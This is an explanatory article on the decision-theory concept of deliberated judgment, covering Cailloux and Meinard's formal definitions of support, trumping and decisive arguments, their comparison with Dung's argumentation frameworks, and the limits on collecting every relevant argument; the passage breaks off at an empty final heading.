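# Deliberated judgment: what a person would conclude after considering every relevant argument

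## What is a deliberated judgment for?

A deliberated judgment is the set of propositions that a person would find justified, by their own standards, after considering every relevant argument and counter-argument. The concept comes from decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to choose. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2018) defines it formally and proposes that professional advisers aim at what a client would conclude after hearing the arguments, which may differ from what the client says first.

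*From decision theory to decision aiding methodology* (Tsoukiàs, 2008) gives the example of a client with a health problem, several possible diagnoses and several proposed treatments. The diagnosis is uncertain, so the outcome of any treatment is too. The client asks an analyst what to do. Suppose the client adds that they would rather avoid surgery. The analyst could take that as final, but the client may never have heard the case for surgery, or may have heard an objection to it and missed the reply. The client's deliberated judgment is what they would think about the treatments after considering every relevant argument. They might then favour surgery or reject it, or two incompatible courses might turn out to be equally defensible.

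### The work of a decision analyst

A decision analyst helps a client reach a decision through structured questioning and modelling. In Tsoukiàs's account, analyst and client first establish who has the problem, who decides and who will bear the consequences. The analyst then proposes a formal version of the problem, which lists the possible actions, the points of view for comparing them and the sort of answer the client wants. After that, the analyst builds a model to evaluate the actions and makes a recommendation in the client's own language. Early choices can rule out options. For example, a client who wants to buy new buses could choose one supplier, one offer or a combination of offers, and an analyst who settles on "one offer" has already assumed that all the buses will come from the same supplier.

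Analysts differ over where the standard for a good decision should come from. In the normative approach it comes from a theory of rational choice. For the health client, the analyst assigns a probability p(d) to each diagnosis d. The analyst also works out with the client a number u(a, d), which measures how good the outcome of treatment a would be if d were the true diagnosis. The recommended treatment is the one with the highest expected utility:

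EU(a) = Σ p(d) × u(a, d), where the sum runs over all the diagnoses.

Suppose a patient has one of two diagnoses, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If surgery is worth 60 under the first and 90 under the second, its expected utility is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 = 69. A drug worth 80 under the first and 20 under the second has an expected utility of 62, so the analyst recommends surgery.

The formula rests on axioms about preferences, including transitivity and independence. Transitivity requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Independence requires anyone who prefers P to Q to also prefer a lottery between P and a third prospect R to the same lottery with Q in place of P. A client who breaks these rules counts as irrational, and the analyst asks them to revise their preferences.

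Descriptive research studies how people actually decide. An analyst can turn it into advice by recommending a strategy that others have followed in similar circumstances, though the standard still comes from outside the client. The word "prescriptive" is used less consistently. *On the rationality of Decision Aiding processes* (Meinard and Tsoukiàs, 2017) discusses its use by David Bell, Howard Raiffa and Amos Tversky, who applied it to work on improving decisions in practice and conceded that such work could count as a branch of the normative. Tsoukiàs uses the word more narrowly, for an approach in which the analyst looks for the client's own way of reasoning and builds the model around it, even if the client's preferences are incomplete or circular. In a constructive approach, the analyst and client work out both the problem and its solution together, so the health client might discover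 that the best thing to do is take a long vacation.

Whether a normative analyst is right to correct a client depends partly on what the client means by a preference. The usual defence of transitivity is that a person with circular preferences would keep paying forever to swap one option for the next. Tsoukiàs answers that this follows only if "I prefer x to y" means "I would pay more for x". It could instead mean that more reasons favour x. Suppose three treatments rank A, B, C on effectiveness; B, C, A on comfort; and C, A, B on cost. Two of the three considerations favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. A client who reports these circular preferences has made no mistake, but still doesn't know which treatment to choose. To decide, they would have to go back to the reasons and argue about them.

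### Shallow preferences and outside standards

For an analyst who distrusts outside standards, simply asking what the client wants is unreliable, because the answer depends on the question. In *About me*, a statement of research interests, Cailloux writes that people facing complex problems have no precise preferences in mind before the modelling starts, and that what they say varies with the phrasing, even between questions that seem equivalent.

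Much of the evidence comes from experiments that describe the same outcomes as gains or as losses. In 1981 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a test in which students chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When other students read that 400 people would die under the certain option, only 22 per cent chose it. The health client could be affected in the same way, since a doctor can describe a treatment by how many patients survive or by how many die. A question can also exclude possible answers. Tsoukiàs points out that asking "where do you want to go this evening?" excludes staying at home.

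Cailloux and Meinard use the term "shallow preferences" for the preferences people express spontaneously, before anyone has shown them arguments. These preferences can change with the wording of a question or with new information. Cailloux expects people to change their preferences as they learn facts about their problem or look at it from another angle. When a client reverses a choice because "200 saved" was reworded as "400 dead", at least one of the two answers seems to be a product of the phrasing. When a client reverses it after learning that the operation is safer than they thought, the change is not an error, but a recommendation based on the earlier answer is no longer supported. The experiments show that a single answer to a single question is weak evidence of a stable opinion, not that people have no stable opinions at all. Accordingly, in the slides *Falsifiability of theories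 of deliberated preferences*, Cailloux (2023) presents deliberated preferences as a complement to shallow ones, not a replacement.

Importing a standard from outside avoids the instability, but it can leave no room for later doubts. Meinard and Tsoukiàs give the example of an official who asks an analyst where to station ambulances. In one version, the two agree at the start to find the smallest number of stations from which an ambulance can reach every village within a set number of minutes, and the analyst solves this with a standard optimisation model. If the official later doubts the solution, they have to hold the doubt back, because neither party may reopen the standard. In another version, the analyst takes the official's own priorities as given, such as which areas matter most and how much public money a level of service is worth, and fits the plan to them. This respects the official,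 but it doesn't show whether they have had the chance to think those priorities through. In a more open version, the analyst questions the request itself, and the official may come to see that the real problem is to make certain residents feel looked after.

Sound advice can also fail because the people it affects reject it. *What is legitimate decision support?* (Meinard and Tsoukiàs, 2022) gives an example. Around 1970, New York's fire department commissioned the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to study where to put the city's fire stations. The study succeeded technically, but politicians and trade unions fought over it, and the controversy drastically reduced the effect of its proposals. A deliberated judgment would not by itself have prevented this, because it is one person's judgment and the dispute involved many people.

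### Why decision theory left arguments out

Cailloux and Meinard trace part of the difficulty to the vocabulary of decision theory. Decision theorists describe a person as an outside observer would, by beliefs, usually expressed as probabilities, and by preferences, usually expressed as a ranking or a utility function. People explain their own choices differently, by giving reasons and arguments. Cailloux and Meinard argue that ignoring these explanations demeans people's understanding of their own actions and cuts decision theorists off from decades of philosophical work on justification. It also leaves analysts with little theory to draw on when they have to explain their advice to clients.

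A defender of the standard vocabulary can fairly describe some arguments as new information, but this is less convincing when an argument concerns how to reason. If the health client fears a long recovery and then learns that recovery takes a week, the client has learned a fact and can update a probability. In one of Cailloux and Meinard's examples, a gardener is choosing between carrots, lettuce and pumpkins. The analyst scores each vegetable on two criteria, adds the scores, and finds that carrots win. The gardener might object that it makes no sense to treat the criteria equally. This objection challenges the step from the scores to the conclusion without changing any fact about carrots, and the analyst needs to know whether the gardener thinks it succeeds.

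Franz Dietrich and Christian List had already tried to bring reasons into the formal theory. In their "reason-based theory of choice", published in 2013, a person's preferences depend on which reasons motivate the person at the time and how the person weighs combinations of them, so a change of reasons can explain a change of preference. According to Cailloux and Meinard, Dietrich and List too complained that decision theorists almost entirely ignore the concept of a reason. Cailloux and Meinard pursue the same project with arguments in place of reasons. Their working assumption is that reasons motivate actions while arguments motivate judgments, and a client who asks "is a better than b?" wants a judgment.

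The charge of neglect needs some qualification. Loui (2013), written well before it was posted online, defended a proposal to treat decision analysis as defeasible reasoning, in which a further argument can overturn a conclusion. Loui contrasted this with the view of Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, two classic writers on probability and utility theory, and admitted that work on the details had barely begun. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since built a large formal theory of argumentation. According to Cailloux and Meinard, though, they typically start from a known list of which arguments defeat which. An analyst working with a client does not have that list, because it depends on what the client would accept.

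Bernard Roy, who worked as a consultant before becoming an academic, already treated the client's acceptance as central. Bouyssou and Vanderpooten (2019), in *Bernard Roy*, describe him as the French pioneer of operations research, the use of mathematical models to plan and run organisations. Cailloux and Meinard take from Roy's 1996 book on decision aiding the view that an important part of the analyst's job is to make sure the client understands and accepts the reasoning behind a recommendation. Tsoukiàs similarly holds that clients should be confident that the model represents them and should feel that they own the result.

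Acceptance alone is a weak test, however. Meinard and Tsoukiàs describe a large Italian company that commissioned a method for evaluating software purchases. The general IT manager nearly dismissed it as too complicated for the staff. The project manager then revealed that the whole procedure ran on a spreadsheet, which the analysts had chosen only to build a quick prototype, and the company went on to use the method for years. The IT manager changed course for reasons that had little to do with the model's reasoning, which had stayed the same. Roy's demand is stricter because it requires the client to accept the reasoning itself.

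### Rationality and non-paternalism

Cailloux and Meinard combine two requirements in the concept, under the names "rationality" and "non-paternalism".

They take their idea of rationality mainly from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. On this view, an action or attitude is rational if the person can account for it and answer other people's possible criticisms with arguments. Preferences need not satisfy a particular set of axioms. A deliberated judgment must therefore survive counter-arguments, including ones the client has not yet heard. This requirement also gives some protection against a persuasive analyst. Meinard and Tsoukiàs observe that if convincing people were enough to make advice legitimate, the most manipulative analyst would give the most legitimate advice. They propose that the analyst actively look for counter-arguments, including from outsiders and people with no say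 in the process, because a misleading case usually depends on leaving out awkward aspects of the matter.

Non-paternalism means that the judgment must be the person's own, with no outside criterion determining which arguments win. The two requirements seem to conflict, because the first allows an analyst to tell clients that they have overlooked something and the second forbids the analyst to overrule them. Cailloux and Meinard reconcile them by allowing arguments from any source, including published research, experts and people with a stake in the outcome, while letting the client decide whether one argument defeats another. If the health client understands a surgeon's reply to their objection and still finds that it doesn't answer the objection, then the reply fails for the purpose of their deliberated judgment, however good the surgeon thinks it is. The idea owes much to "reflective equilibrium",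 the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls's term for a state in which a person's opinions have become stable under revision.

An analyst who works this way presents an argument to the client, along with whatever speaks against it, and checks whether the client endorses it. Cailloux and Meinard think that clients would then have compelling reasons to believe that they decide better with help than without it. Defenders of utility theory might expect this approach to give the same result as theirs, because they think anyone who hears the case for the axioms will accept them. Cailloux and Meinard think it is debatable how persuasive that case is. The analyst would have to find out whether it still convinces a client who has also heard the case against the axioms.

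The approach itself depends on norms. Cailloux and Meinard say that anyone who uses deliberated judgments to give advice has to accept both rationality and non-paternalism as sound, and their later paper, *On justifying the norms underlying decision support* (Meinard and Cailloux, 2020), starts from the observation that recommendations unavoidably depend on norms. Some clients may not accept these two norms. A client who wants to follow a gut feeling or a religious authority can offer that as an argument, because Cailloux and Meinard count anything that can support a proposition as an argument. But the client must then consider counter-arguments to it, as with any other argument, and a client who refuses has rejected a standard that came from the analyst.

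## How is a deliberated judgment defined?

Cailloux and Meinard published their definition in the journal *Theory and Decision* in 2020. It applies to one client with one question, and it uses only the client's views about which arguments support a proposition and which defeat others.

### Topics, arguments and perspectives

The topic, T, is the set of propositions on which the client wants to take a stance. A proposition here is any claim that someone can state in ordinary language, such as "surgery is the best treatment for me". If the client wants to rank some options, T contains three propositions for each pair of options a and b: a ought to rank above b, b ought to rank above a, and the two ought to tie. Three options make three pairs, so T has nine propositions.

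An argument is anything that can support a proposition or undermine such support. An argument that undermines another is a counter-argument. An argument can be a few words long or contain many smaller arguments, including replies to possible objections. S* is the set of all arguments the client has to consider. It may contain only the arguments available around the time of the decision, or every argument that anyone could ever raise. The definitions below are the same in either case.

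A person may react differently to the same argument at different times. Cailloux and Meinard allow for this with the idea of a perspective, which is everything that determines how the client would react to the arguments in S* at a given moment. It includes the arguments the client has in mind and things like their mood. Hearing a new argument or forgetting an old one can change the client's perspective. Nobody has to find out what a perspective contains, because Cailloux and Meinard use the idea only to express that a client might accept an objection at one time and reject it at another.

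### Support and trumping

An argument s supports a proposition t, written s ⇝ t, when the client thinks they should endorse t if s holds. The client may doubt that s holds. For example, "surgery is best because it has no risks" supports surgery even for a client who knows that surgery has risks.

Whether an argument supports a proposition doesn't vary between perspectives, because Cailloux and Meinard assume the propositions will be clear enough that the client won't change their mind about what supports them. If this turned out to be wrong in practice, they would make support depend on perspectives too.

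Trumping does vary. An argument s2 trumps another argument s1 in a perspective if the client then thinks that s2 makes s1 ineffective, so that s1 can no longer support a proposition or defeat another argument. Four relations describe how the client's opinion varies:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s2 ▷∃ s1 | s2 trumps s1 in at least one perspective |
| s2 ⋫∃ s1 | s2 fails to trump s1 in at least one perspective |
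| s2 ▷∀ s1 | s2 trumps s1 in every perspective ("always trumps") |
| s2 ⋫∀ s1 | s2 trumps s1 in no perspective ("never trumps") |

Cailloux and Meinard start from the two relations marked ∃ and define the other two as their negations. s2 always trumps s1 when s2 ⋫∃ s1 is false, and never trumps it when s2 ▷∃ s1 is false. Both ∃ relations hold for the same pair of arguments if the client's verdict depends on the perspective, so "never trumps" is a stronger claim than "does not always trump".

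Suppose a client thinks option a should rank above option b because a is better on every criterion on their list. Someone objects that the list leaves out fairness, and that a is less fair. If the client accepts the objection today, it trumps the original argument in at least one perspective. But if the client later stops caring about fairness, the objection no longer defeats the argument, so the objection doesn't always trump it.

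The ∃ relations come first because an analyst can observe them. The analyst shows the client two arguments, s1 and s2, and asks which, if either, trumps the other. The client answers from their current perspective, so saying that s2 trumps s1 establishes s2 ▷∃ s1, and denying it establishes s2 ⋫∃ s1. No number of such answers can establish that s2 always trumps s1, because there may be perspectives the client hasn't been in yet.

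Two arguments can't trump each other in the same perspective. If a client finds both plausible but neither strong enough to defeat the other, neither trumps the other. In a footnote, Cailloux and Meinard compare trumping to strict preference, because the client has to favour one argument over the other. An analyst therefore doesn't need to distinguish cases where two arguments defeat each other from cases where neither defeats the other. A client can still think that s2 trumps s1 on one day and that s1 trumps s2 on another.

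### Decisive arguments and justifiable propositions

The remaining definitions build on these relations. The client is i, and the client's deliberated judgment is T_i.

| Term | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| s is decisive | for every s′ in S*, s′ ⋫∀ s | no argument trumps s in any perspective |
| t is justifiable | there is a decisive s in S* with s ⇝ t | at least one decisive argument supports t |
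| t is untenable | for every s in S* with s ⇝ t, there is a decisive c with c ▷∀ s | for each argument in favour of t, some decisive argument always trumps it |
| the situation is clear-cut | every t in T is justifiable or untenable | the arguments settle the status of every proposition |
| deliberated judgment | T_i = {t in T : t is justifiable} | the set of all the justifiable propositions in the topic |

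Cailloux and Meinard write "justifiable" instead of "justified" because the client may not accept the proposition yet. The client may never have heard the decisive argument for it. Likewise, a client may currently believe something untenable.

No proposition can be both justifiable and untenable. A justifiable proposition has a supporting argument that nothing trumps in any perspective, but if the proposition were also untenable, something would have to trump that argument in every perspective.

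An untenable proposition is ruled out for as long as S* stays the same, but a justifiable proposition may still have a justifiable rival, so the client may have more to decide.

Some arguments are decisive because they are so simple that the client accepts them in any perspective. Others are long and include a reply to every objection. A single perspective is enough to disqualify either kind. Cailloux and Meinard count mood as part of a perspective and don't exclude any moods. If an objection to surgery convinces the health client only when they panic at three in the morning, the argument for surgery that it defeats still isn't decisive. The proposition "I should have the surgery" may still be justifiable, but only if another argument for it remains undefeated even during the panic.

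### A weather forecast

Cailloux and Meinard illustrate the definitions with a person who wonders about the proposition t, "it will rain tomorrow". There are four arguments:

- s1: it will rain tomorrow because the weather forecast predicts rain.
- s2: forecasts are often wrong, so they are not a reliable guide to tomorrow's weather.
- s3: forecasts are often wrong but are right more often than wrong, so they are reliable.
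- s: the forecast predicts rain. It may be wrong, but forecasts are right more often than wrong, so the prediction is a good enough basis for expecting rain.

The person thinks s1 and s support t. Suppose they have two possible perspectives. In p1, they have s1 and s2 in mind but have not thought about s3. In p2, they have also thought about s3. The table gives the verdict they would reach in each perspective if asked.

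| Question | In p1 | In p2 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does s2 trump s1? | yes | no | s2 ▷∃ s1, so s1 is not decisive |
| Does s3 trump s2? | yes | yes | s3 ▷∀ s2, so s2 is not decisive |
| Does any argument trump s3? | no | no | s3 is decisive |
| Does any argument trump s? | no | no | s is decisive |

Although s3 defeats s2, the only objection to s1, s1 isn't decisive because it contains no reply to s2. A person who believes it will rain because of s1 could give up that belief on hearing s2, and would recover it only if s3 also came to mind. The longer argument s includes both the point that forecasts are often wrong and the reason that doesn't matter, so even in p1, a person who considers s finds the objection answered. Since s is decisive and supports t, the proposition is justifiable and T_i = {t}. The person might still deny that it will rain until someone shows them s.

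Argumentation theorists call the recovery of an argument after its attacker is defeated "reinstatement". Under Cailloux and Meinard's definition, reinstatement doesn't make the original argument decisive, so a new argument has to replace it. If S* did not contain s or another decisive argument for rain, t would not be justifiable. Their proof that a situation is clear-cut therefore assumes, among other conditions, that such replacements exist.

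### Gaps and conflicts in the judgment

Without s, the proposition that it will rain would be neither justifiable nor untenable. It would not be untenable because its only supporting argument would be s1, and no decisive argument always trumps s1. The argument s2 trumps s1 only in p1, and s2 is not decisive.

An unstable opinion can create the same kind of gap. Suppose the only argument for surgery is that it works faster than the drug, and the only objection is that the recovery would be unpleasant. On some days the client thinks the objection defeats the argument, on other days they don't, and no further argument settles the matter. The argument for surgery isn't decisive, because the objection sometimes defeats it, so the deliberated judgment leaves surgery out. But surgery isn't untenable, since the objection doesn't always succeed, and the analyst would be wrong to tell the client that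 the arguments had refuted it.

Two incompatible propositions can also both be justifiable. In a variant of the weather example, the topic contains two predictions, one forecasting rain and the other no rain. The person finds the two sources equally credible and considers nothing else relevant, so neither forecast trumps the other. Both are decisive, and the deliberated judgment contains both "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will not rain tomorrow". Cailloux and Meinard don't consider the person incoherent, because the person has no means of deciding between the two propositions, like a scientist who finds two contradictory hypotheses plausible. They think part of an analyst's job is to reveal such ties.

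The result depends on what else is in S*. Suppose it also contains the argument that two equally credible forecasts cancel out when they disagree, so neither gives any reason to expect rain or dry weather. If the person accepts this argument in every perspective and nothing trumps it, it always trumps both forecasts, so both predictions are untenable and the deliberated judgment is empty. If the person thinks that each forecast still gives some reason to believe its prediction, both predictions stay in the deliberated judgment. Cailloux and Meinard note that merely pointing out that the forecasts contradict each other is not enough to remove the predictions.

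A tie between actions is easier to use than a tie between beliefs. When someone has equal reason to take either of two actions, either is usually a reasonable choice, which *Practical vs epistemic reasons* (2021) calls "permissive balancing", a term from the philosopher Selim Berker. Equal reasons to believe and to disbelieve something don't seem to give a person the same freedom. A client whose deliberated judgment contains both "choose the drug" and "choose surgery" can reasonably pick either, but a person with two conflicting weather forecasts can't reasonably just pick one to believe. The set T_i has the same form in both cases, so the analyst has to explain what the tie means.

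A tie of this sort also differs from a judgment that two options are equally good. In a ranking problem, "a ought to rank above b" and "b ought to rank above a" may both be justifiable even though "a and b ought to tie" is not, because the claim of equality needs its own decisive argument.

A proposition is untenable if every argument for it has a decisive counter-argument, so a proposition with no supporting arguments is trivially untenable. For example, if nobody has counted the leaves on a certain tree, S* may contain nothing that the client regards as supporting either "the number of leaves is even" or "the number of leaves is odd". Both propositions are then untenable, and the situation counts as clear-cut. "Untenable" therefore doesn't mean "false", and an analyst who reports that a proposition is untenable should add whether anyone has offered an argument for it.

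### No adding up of reasons

None of these definitions uses the number of arguments or a measure of their strength. A proposition with one decisive argument for it has the same status as a proposition with ten. The number of arguments for a proposition also makes no difference if each one loses to a counter-argument.

This can look like a mistake, because reasons that are too weak on their own are sometimes strong enough together. Prakken, in *Accrual of arguments*, calls this a familiar phenomenon of practical reasoning. *Arguments and Defeat* gives an example in which two arguments, α1 and α2, support the conclusion that John must be punished, and an argument β opposes it. β defeats either one alone, but α1 and α2 together defeat β.

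Cailloux and Meinard's trump relation holds between single arguments, so it can't express that α1 and α2 jointly defeat β. If β always trumps each of them, nothing ever trumps β, and no other argument supports the conclusion that John must be punished, that conclusion is untenable. But if S* also contains the combined argument "α1 and α2 both hold, and together they outweigh β", and the client thinks that nothing trumps it, the conclusion is justifiable. Any weighing therefore has to take place inside a single argument that the client thinks nothing trumps.

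A numerical method can also be part of an argument. One of Cailloux and Meinard's examples is the argument that *a* ought to rank above *b* because *a* is better on three criteria and *b* on only one. The client can reject this argument's method of counting, just as the gardener could object to adding up the scores. An expected-utility calculation can be an argument of this kind too.

The advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance how reasons combine, and there may be no general rule for it. The philosopher John Pollock, who developed an influential theory of defeasible reasoning, rejected the idea that arguments reinforce one another, but *Arguments and Defeat* disagrees with him. Ordinary cases support both views. Two witnesses are usually more convincing than one, but less so if their stories match word for word, because they may have agreed on them beforehand. A rule that simply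 added the two testimonies would miss this difference. It would also be an outside standard, which the non-paternalism requirement excludes.

The disadvantage is that the client's answer can depend on whether anyone has stated the combined argument. Suppose the drug has six small advantages over surgery. Each one alone is outweighed by the argument that surgery is more effective, but the client might prefer the drug if they saw all six together. Six considerations have 63 possible combinations, counting each one alone, and ten have 1,023. S* may well contain all of them, but an analyst with a short list of arguments could easily leave out the one that matters. A deliberated judgment also has no degrees, so it doesn't distinguish a proposition that narrowly survives every objection from one the client finds obvious.

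### Dung's argumentation frameworks

Cailloux and Meinard adapted their approach from formal argumentation theory in artificial intelligence, much of which builds on Phan Minh Dung's work. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), Dung set out to formalise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best.

An argumentation framework, as Dung defines it, consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. It doesn't otherwise use the arguments' content. A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks itself or another member. A set S defends an argument A if S contains an attacker of every argument that attacks A, and A is then acceptable with respect to S. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

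To find which arguments a cautious reasoner should accept, Dung defines a function F. For any set S of arguments, F(S) is the set of arguments that S can defend. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. In a finite framework, it can be found by starting with the empty set and applying F until the result stops changing.

For the weather example without the longer argument s, the attacks are s2 on s1 and s3 on s2. The calculation takes three steps:

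1. F(∅) = {s3}, because s3 is the only argument without an attacker.
2. F({s3}) = {s1, s3}, because s3 attacks s2, which is the only attacker of s1.
3. F({s1, s3}) = {s1, s3}, so this is the grounded extension.

Adding s gives the grounded extension {s1, s3, s}, whether or not s2 attacks s, because s3 would defend s as well.

s1 belongs to Dung's grounded extension but isn't decisive under Cailloux and Meinard's definition. Dung allows other arguments in the same group to defend an argument, and s3 can defend s1. Cailloux and Meinard require each decisive argument to withstand objections alone. When s is available, both approaches support the conclusion that it will rain. Without s, the grounded extension still contains an argument for rain, but the deliberated judgment no longer contains the proposition that it will rain.

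Dung also defines a bolder standard, the preferred extension, which is an admissible set that can't be enlarged without ceasing to be admissible. The weather example has only one, which is the same as the grounded extension. Dung proves that this happens whenever there is no infinite chain of arguments in which each attacks the one before it.

The two conflicting forecasts form such a chain, because if each attacks the other, the attacks go back and forth forever. Dung discusses a well-known case with the same structure, the "Nixon diamond". One argument concludes that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other concludes that he wasn't a pacifist, because he was a Republican. The empty set can't defend either argument against the other, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. The two preferred extensions each contain one of the arguments.

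Argumentation theorists call this the difference between sceptical and credulous acceptance. Under the standard definitions, restated in *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025), an argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one extension of a given kind and sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. With preferred extensions, each forecast is credulously accepted and neither is sceptically accepted.

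The deliberated judgment in the two-forecasts example resembles credulous acceptance, since it includes both predictions. But Dung's preferred extensions put the two sides in separate sets, while T_i puts them in one, so it doesn't show which propositions the client could hold together. Cailloux and Meinard mention the similarity in a footnote and leave a detailed comparison to others. Cailloux's later definition uses sequences of arguments, and under it a person can't have decisive arguments for two different options.

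Prakken (2006), in *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning*, argues that in some contexts people should use different standards for beliefs and actions. In his example, a lecturer named John wants to finish a paper on Friday but has promised to give a talk in a distant town that day. He can't work in a car or on a bus, and he has no reason to prefer one goal over the other, so he can rationally choose either. One friend then tells him about a train on which he could work, and another warns him of a rail strike. John trusts them equally, so it would not be rational for him to choose to believe that the train will run and plan his Friday around it.

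Prakken holds that John should list the courses of action that he can defend and that rest on sceptically acceptable beliefs, and then choose among them. In the earlier examples, this would keep both of the equally good treatments but drop both weather forecasts. Cailloux and Meinard's definition does not separate beliefs from actions in this way. A client who agrees with Prakken can still get the same result, because the principle that conflicting evidence cancels out is itself an argument, and the client may find that it always trumps both forecasts.

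### From attacks to the client's reactions

Unlike Dung, Cailloux and Meinard do not start from a given list of attacks. They argue that it may be difficult or impossible to establish objectively which arguments attack which, and that an analyst who wants to know the client's opinion does not need an objective answer. They also think researchers in formal argumentation theory pay too little attention to how an analyst could find out which arguments a real person endorses, and to whether the analyst should stay neutral or offer the person new arguments.

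Some evidence suggests that people disagree about which arguments attack each other. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2017) criticise the assumption that there is a "universal attack relation" that everyone in a discussion would recognise. They recruited 69 people online to judge one or both of two dialogues about flu vaccines. In one dialogue, a speaker claims that hospital staff need only wear a mask because the virus is airborne, and the other speaker replies that the virus also spreads by touch. At each of five stages, participants rated how much they agreed with the statements and said whether one statement was a reason for or against another.

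Participants did not always see the relations Polberg and Hunter had intended. Sometimes they thought two statements were connected but couldn't say how. New and correct information didn't necessarily change their beliefs, and some relied on personal knowledge they might not disclose. Careless reading is unlikely to explain all of this, because Polberg and Hunter kept only 80 of the 156 responses, those from participants who did well enough on tests of language, attention and comprehension. They call the study exploratory and its results indicative.

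Researchers can reduce such disagreement in an experiment by choosing their examples carefully. *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (2019) advises picking arguments for which people will judge whether one attacks another, and in which direction, as the researchers intended. An analyst has less freedom to choose, since the arguments that matter to a client may be the ones that people read differently.

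Polberg and Hunter respond by keeping Dung's frameworks and adding probabilities. In one of their examples, an observer is unsure whether a person knows of two arguments, A and B, and whether the person thinks that A attacks B. The observer gives probability 0.81 to the person knowing both and seeing no attack, 0.09 to knowing both and seeing the attack, 0.01 to knowing only A, and 0.09 to knowing only B. The person accepts B if they know of it and see no attack on it, which is true in the first and last cases, so the probability that they accept B is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. These probabilities describe the observer's uncertainty about the person, whereas Cailloux and Meinard use perspectives to describe changes in the person's own mind and attach no probabilities to them.

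Other theorists keep an objective attack relation and add information about the client's values or preferences. They then have to distinguish between a client who sees that s3 attacks s2 but thinks the attack is unimportant and a client for whom s3 doesn't attack s2 at all. Cailloux and Meinard don't need this distinction, because s3 doesn't trump s2 in either case.

Relying on the client's reactions makes it harder to deal with misunderstandings. With an objective attack relation, an analyst could say that the client has overlooked an attack or imagined one. Under Cailloux and Meinard's definition, if a client misreads an objection and concludes that it defeats an argument, the objection does trump the argument in that perspective, so the argument isn't decisive. Explaining the objection again may change the client's mind, but it can't make the argument decisive, because the earlier perspective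 still counts. But the analyst can reword the argument to prevent the misreading. The new version is a separate argument, and the client may find that nothing trumps it.

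## What does "every relevant argument" include?

A client's deliberated judgment depends on which arguments S* contains. Cailloux and Meinard distinguish a pragmatic reading, in which S* contains the arguments available around the time of the decision, from an idealised reading, in which it contains every possible argument, even undiscovered ones.

### Fixed and changing judgments

On the idealised reading, S* never grows, so a client's deliberated judgment never changes. A discovery can only help the client find out what that judgment is. On the pragmatic reading, the judgment can change as new arguments appear, so two people with the same question and the same dispositions could have different deliberated judgments because one of them asked ten years earlier.

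A surgeon in 1840 who weighed every argument available at the time might have found it justifiable not to wash their hands before operating. On the idealised reading, S* already included the arguments from germ theory, although nobody could have stated them then, and they might have made the same proposition untenable.

Cailloux and Meinard expect the idealised reading to be useful mainly for philosophical exploration, because nobody has access to the set of arguments it requires. They expect the pragmatic reading to prevail in practice, but "available" is vague. An argument may exist only in an untranslated journal, or a client may know two facts that together answer an objection without having connected them. Cailloux and Meinard don't say whether such arguments count as available.

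The idealised set contains everything anyone could say, including misleading arguments that the client would find persuasive.

### Why an analyst can't collect all the arguments

Even on the pragmatic reading, Cailloux and Meinard think that an analyst will know only part of S* in all but the most trivial cases. To claim a complete list, the analyst would have to maintain that reading the literature and consulting experts and stakeholders had turned up all the relevant knowledge, and that the list captured every difference in wording that could affect the client's reaction.

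Considering every wording of an argument is a severe demand. A ten-word argument with three acceptable choices for each word has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions. In Cailloux and Meinard's example of ranking options, S* is the set of all English sentences, which is infinite because English has no longest sentence. Most of these sentences are irrelevant to the client's question and do no harm, because they neither support a proposition nor trump an argument. Rewordings are more troublesome because, as Cailloux and Meinard point out, if a counter-argument trumps an argument, almost any slight rewording of the counter-argument probably will too. They deal with this by looking for a "clear and covering" set, a limited set of arguments that makes all the others unnecessary.

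Even with a complete list of arguments, the analyst would still have to find out how the client reacts to them. A list of 1,000 arguments contains 499,500 pairs. At one question a minute, asking about every pair would take 8,325 hours, and each answer would describe only the client's perspective at the time.

### A verdict that reverses

Suppose the health client wants to know whether to accept the proposition t, "surgery is the best treatment for me". The following arguments become available one at a time:

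- s1: surgery is best because, according to the hospital's figures, it cures more patients than the drug.
- s2: those figures are worthless because the hospital left out patients who died soon after their operations.
- s3: an audit found that the hospital did include those patients.
- s4: the hospital's figures favour surgery. Critics say that they leave out early deaths, but an audit found that they include them, so surgery is best.
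- s5: the audit covered a different year, so it shows nothing about these figures.

Only s1 and s4 support t. Assume the client accepts each objection on hearing it and gives it up only when they have the reply in mind. Assume also they can have in mind, at each stage, only the arguments available so far.

| New argument | What changes | Status of t |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | Nothing trumps s1 | justifiable |
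| s2 | s2 always trumps s1, and nothing trumps s2 | untenable |
| s3 | s3 trumps s2, but s2 still trumps s1 whenever the client doesn't have s3 in mind | neither |
| s4 | Nothing trumps s4 | justifiable |
| s5 | s5 always trumps s3 and s4 | neither |

The proposition t goes from justifiable to untenable, back to justifiable, and then to neither. By the end, s2 is no longer decisive against it, because s3 still trumps s2 when the client has s3 but not s5 in mind. A critic could fix this with a longer objection saying that the figures leave out early deaths and that the audit covered the wrong year. If the client always accepted that objection, t would be untenable again. So objections, like the arguments they attack, need restating after a reply.

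The client could not have known at any stage which verdict would last. A single counter-argument is enough to show that an argument isn't decisive, but showing that it is decisive requires ruling out every possible counter-argument. Showing that t isn't justifiable is no easier, because someone may still find a better argument for it. So whatever verdict today's arguments support, the full set of relevant arguments could support either one.

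The reversals might also never stop. Suppose every argument for surgery eventually met an objection, and every objection prompted a new argument for surgery. The client would repeatedly find t justifiable, but t would not be justifiable on the idealised reading, because no single argument for it would survive every objection.

### Unconceived objections

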